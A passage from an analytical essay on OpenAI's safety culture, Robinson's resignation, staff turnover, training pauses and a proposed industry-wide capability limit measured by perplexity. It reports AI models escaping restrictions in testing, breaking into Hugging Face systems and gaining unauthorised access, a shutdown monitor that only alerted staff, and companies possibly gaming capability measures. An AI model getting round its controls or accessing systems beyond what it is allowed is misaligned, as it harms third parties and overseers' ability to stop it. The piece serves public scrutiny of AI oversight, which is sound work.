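The figures are invented, but they show why a falling count of incidents would not answer Robinson.

He also feared that some failures would leave no chance to try again. He quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Christiano had written that the rapid growth of AI capabilities carried a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay.

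OpenAI's argument works if serious problems first appear in a form mild enough to correct, as the abuse of GPT-3 did. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The immediate damage was limited, so a defender of trial and error could count this as a useful warning. Robinson instead concluded that a company where such things could happen was no place to develop minds that might be cleverer than people.

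### How the safeguards failed

In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee said that the company carefully monitored what AI agents did on its internal coding platform. But it did not, by default, monitor the separate system where it tested models. The employee said that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI for some time, and that staff always tried to patch the gaps but could not patch everything a creative AI might do.

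OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but they failed again when a model in training got round its restrictions. The monitoring system was meant to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, another Chinese account of Robinson's essay.

Both failures happened before release, so a gradual public release could not have prevented them. OpenAI cannot foresee everything hundreds of millions of customers will do, but it sets the conditions of its own tests. Its staff can use ordinary hazard analysis to ask beforehand what would happen if a model got out and the automatic shutdown failed. They can also trigger the alarm deliberately before a run to check whether the shutdown follows, much as a steamboat inspector put a boiler under pressure before anyone lit the fire.

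Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with several layers of safeguards and careful planning. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he accepted that people would always make mistakes but wanted to ensure that no single one could lead to disaster. He thought the summer's errors were typical of a company whose staff worked so quickly and flexibly.

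Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticised AI companies' use of terms such as "safety case", supported him on this. She told Booth that nuclear plants often physically disconnect their most important systems from the internet, whereas technology companies commonly rely on software barriers. But physical separation makes a model less useful, and OpenAI could not isolate a commercial product this way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, warned Booth that even the best current practices might not contain a sufficiently capable model.

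### Did OpenAI lack the expertise?

Robinson wrote that AI companies did not know how to work this way but other people did (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also said, in 华尔街见闻's translation, that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, keeping reactors from melting down or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. 凤凰网 reports the same remark.

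This is one man's recollection of a company with thousands of employees, so it does not prove that no such person worked there. OpenAI had used this kind of expertise before he arrived. Khlaaf, who had audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, once worked for OpenAI as a contractor. In 2022 she and four co-authors, including Joshua Achiam and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, published *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, which adapted hazard analysis to AI that writes programs.

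That paper makes it hard to blame OpenAI's later failures on ignorance of the method or a belief that it could not apply to language models, because OpenAI staff had helped adapt it four years before the July incident. If Robinson is right about his colleagues, few of them had used the method in work where mistakes can kill people.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that he led the team that explained OpenAI's models and their risks to outsiders. He is therefore a good witness to how hurried the launches were, but a weaker one on how to build a barrier around a model. His wealth has no bearing on whether an alarm shut down a training run, though some readers dismissed him as one more employee who had found his conscience after making his money.

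He traced the problem to culture more than to missing rules. He argued that Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme confidence, while dangerous technology requires humility. His former colleagues were clever, worked hard and tried to make good choices, but they were always rushing to the next launch and rarely had the chance to consider large changes. He concluded that pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies, and in a later interview he called for government regulation like that of nuclear power and aviation.

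OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage and secure, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures address the gaps that the summer's failures exposed. As reported, the reply covered pace and security but not Robinson's point about whom the company hires.

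### Changes among the safety staff

OpenAI had reorganised its safety work several times before Robinson left. Its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, dissolved when its leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Brundage, who led work on preparing for AGI, left that October. Gizmodo lists the later changes, up to the summer of 2026.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a team called Mission Alignment and gave its leader, Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Achiam, who had attacked his own field for rejecting other industries' safety practices, resigned in July. News broke four days later that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of alignment.

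Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Wired that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases. As a result, he said, coordinating safety work was harder than ever. His remark does not establish why Heidecke left. Gizmodo considered the suspicion that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to launch products faster, and found no direct evidence for it. A young company may also have good reason to keep moving its safety checks as its products change.

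Chen's remark is still some of the best evidence that speed was making safety work harder, because he was a senior manager, not a critic. It also fits what Robinson said about sprinting from launch to launch.

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers at the start of October, saying an investigation had confirmed that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. Achiam responded that researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but that OpenAI needed to say what kind of information was involved so that others could judge whether such a severe step was justified. 华尔街见闻 presented the dismissals as the collapse of a safety faction, but this is an inference. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

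People also joined OpenAI, including Christiano, whose new post put him on the committee that has the final say on its safety decisions. He is one of the best-known people worried about AI's risks, and OpenAI would be unlikely to give him that power if it simply wanted to silence them.

Whatever its causes, turnover on this scale leaves few of the staff able to remember why the company adopted a particular precaution or which earlier failure it was meant to prevent. Fast hiring would have the same effect even if few people left. After three and a half years, Robinson was already among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. In older industries, a new head of safety inherits a safety management system and does not have to start again. Uber's self-driving group had no safety department when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. OpenAI had several safety teams, but kept changing who led them and how they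 fitted together.

### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI did slow down some of its work. After the July incident, it said it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework. In August, the reporter Alex Heath learned that OpenAI had paused the training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. A larger training run for a later model was still on hold while OpenAI put new safeguards in place. In Heath's report, quoted by the blog thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down.

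The evidence for the pause comes from OpenAI itself. Besides Altman's remark, the company said in its October reply to Robinson that it paused training when necessary, and PowerTalk 96.7's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models until more safeguards were ready. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for how long Astra's training stopped.

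In September, Sam Altman told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the pace of development the same month in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in part. He said the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. But he warned against using this need as an excuse for recklessness, and called the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd.

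Pachocki's argument shows how a company can take a risk seriously and still hurry. If rivals' models are dangerous and only a more capable model can defend against them, delay is also a safety risk. The argument is weaker when the defensive model must be trained and tested with the same systems that have just failed. It would also justify speed at every company, since each can regard the others' models as the threat.

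At the end of September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its launch because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Jain said the model fell short of OpenAI's high standard. This is better evidence than anything Altman or Pachocki said, because the company gave up a launch. It also shows a pre-release check working as it should. In April 2025 OpenAI had overridden its testers' doubts about a flattering chatbot, a much less important model.

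The two-week pause was a smaller sacrifice, since it delayed a project without ending it. The hold on the larger run had no announced end date and could set OpenAI back much further. But all these decisions followed the July incident, so they could mean that OpenAI had become more cautious in general, or that it was strengthening its safeguards after something went wrong, as it had always done. Whether OpenAI slows down again without a recent incident will show which explanation is right.

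### A limit for every company

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

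This reverses the order of iterative deployment, because a company would have to justify its safeguards before building anything more capable. Robinson had asked for something close to this eight weeks earlier.

The plan needs a measure of ability that every company can use. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester notes the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, takes the geometric mean of these probabilities and divides 1 by the result. Suppose that for three successive words the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

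(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = 1/4, so the perplexity is 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as somebody choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so under a limit, companies would agree not to go below a set figure until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. Perplexity is a practical measure because it is a single number, takes little computation, and can often be predicted before a training run from the amount of computing power and data that developers plan to use.

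Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it a much better programmer or researcher without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning. He also thought the measure was easy to game. A developer under such a limit would have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is, for example by making it do badly on the test text.

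Kaplan's objections concern the measure, and using several tests would address some of them. A harder problem is that no measure of a model's ability covers how a company uses and guards the model. Capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks have the same weakness. A common limit would therefore depend mostly on the requirement for "adequate safeguards", and companies would need to agree on who decides what is adequate. Still, two fierce competitors were now discussing in public how to measure a common limit, and one was releasing figures that might help the other. An agreement between them would be hard to reconcile with the view that competition makes restraint impossible.

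### How typical is OpenAI?

Anthropic, the other leading American AI company, also released models quickly, had failures of control during testing and occasionally decided to wait. In April it disclosed that one of its internal models had gained access it was not supposed to have, and it later admitted leaving some of its weapons filters off for months. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent people who had publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within about a week in February, though their reasons varied.

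The staffing evidence is narrower, because Robinson's remark about his colleagues covers only OpenAI. Nobody has published comparable figures for how many people at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies have worked in aviation or nuclear safety. There is also no good comparison of how often safety staff leave each company. Former OpenAI employees write essays and reporters follow the company's reorganisations closely, so departures may be in the news often partly because the company is well known.

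Disclosure distorts the comparison in a similar way. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require companies to report a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI did not have to disclose the July incident, although Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. A company that keeps quiet about a smaller failure breaks neither law and will look safer than one that reports it. In aviation, regulators can compare airlines because they must report serious incidents whether or not anyone was hurt.
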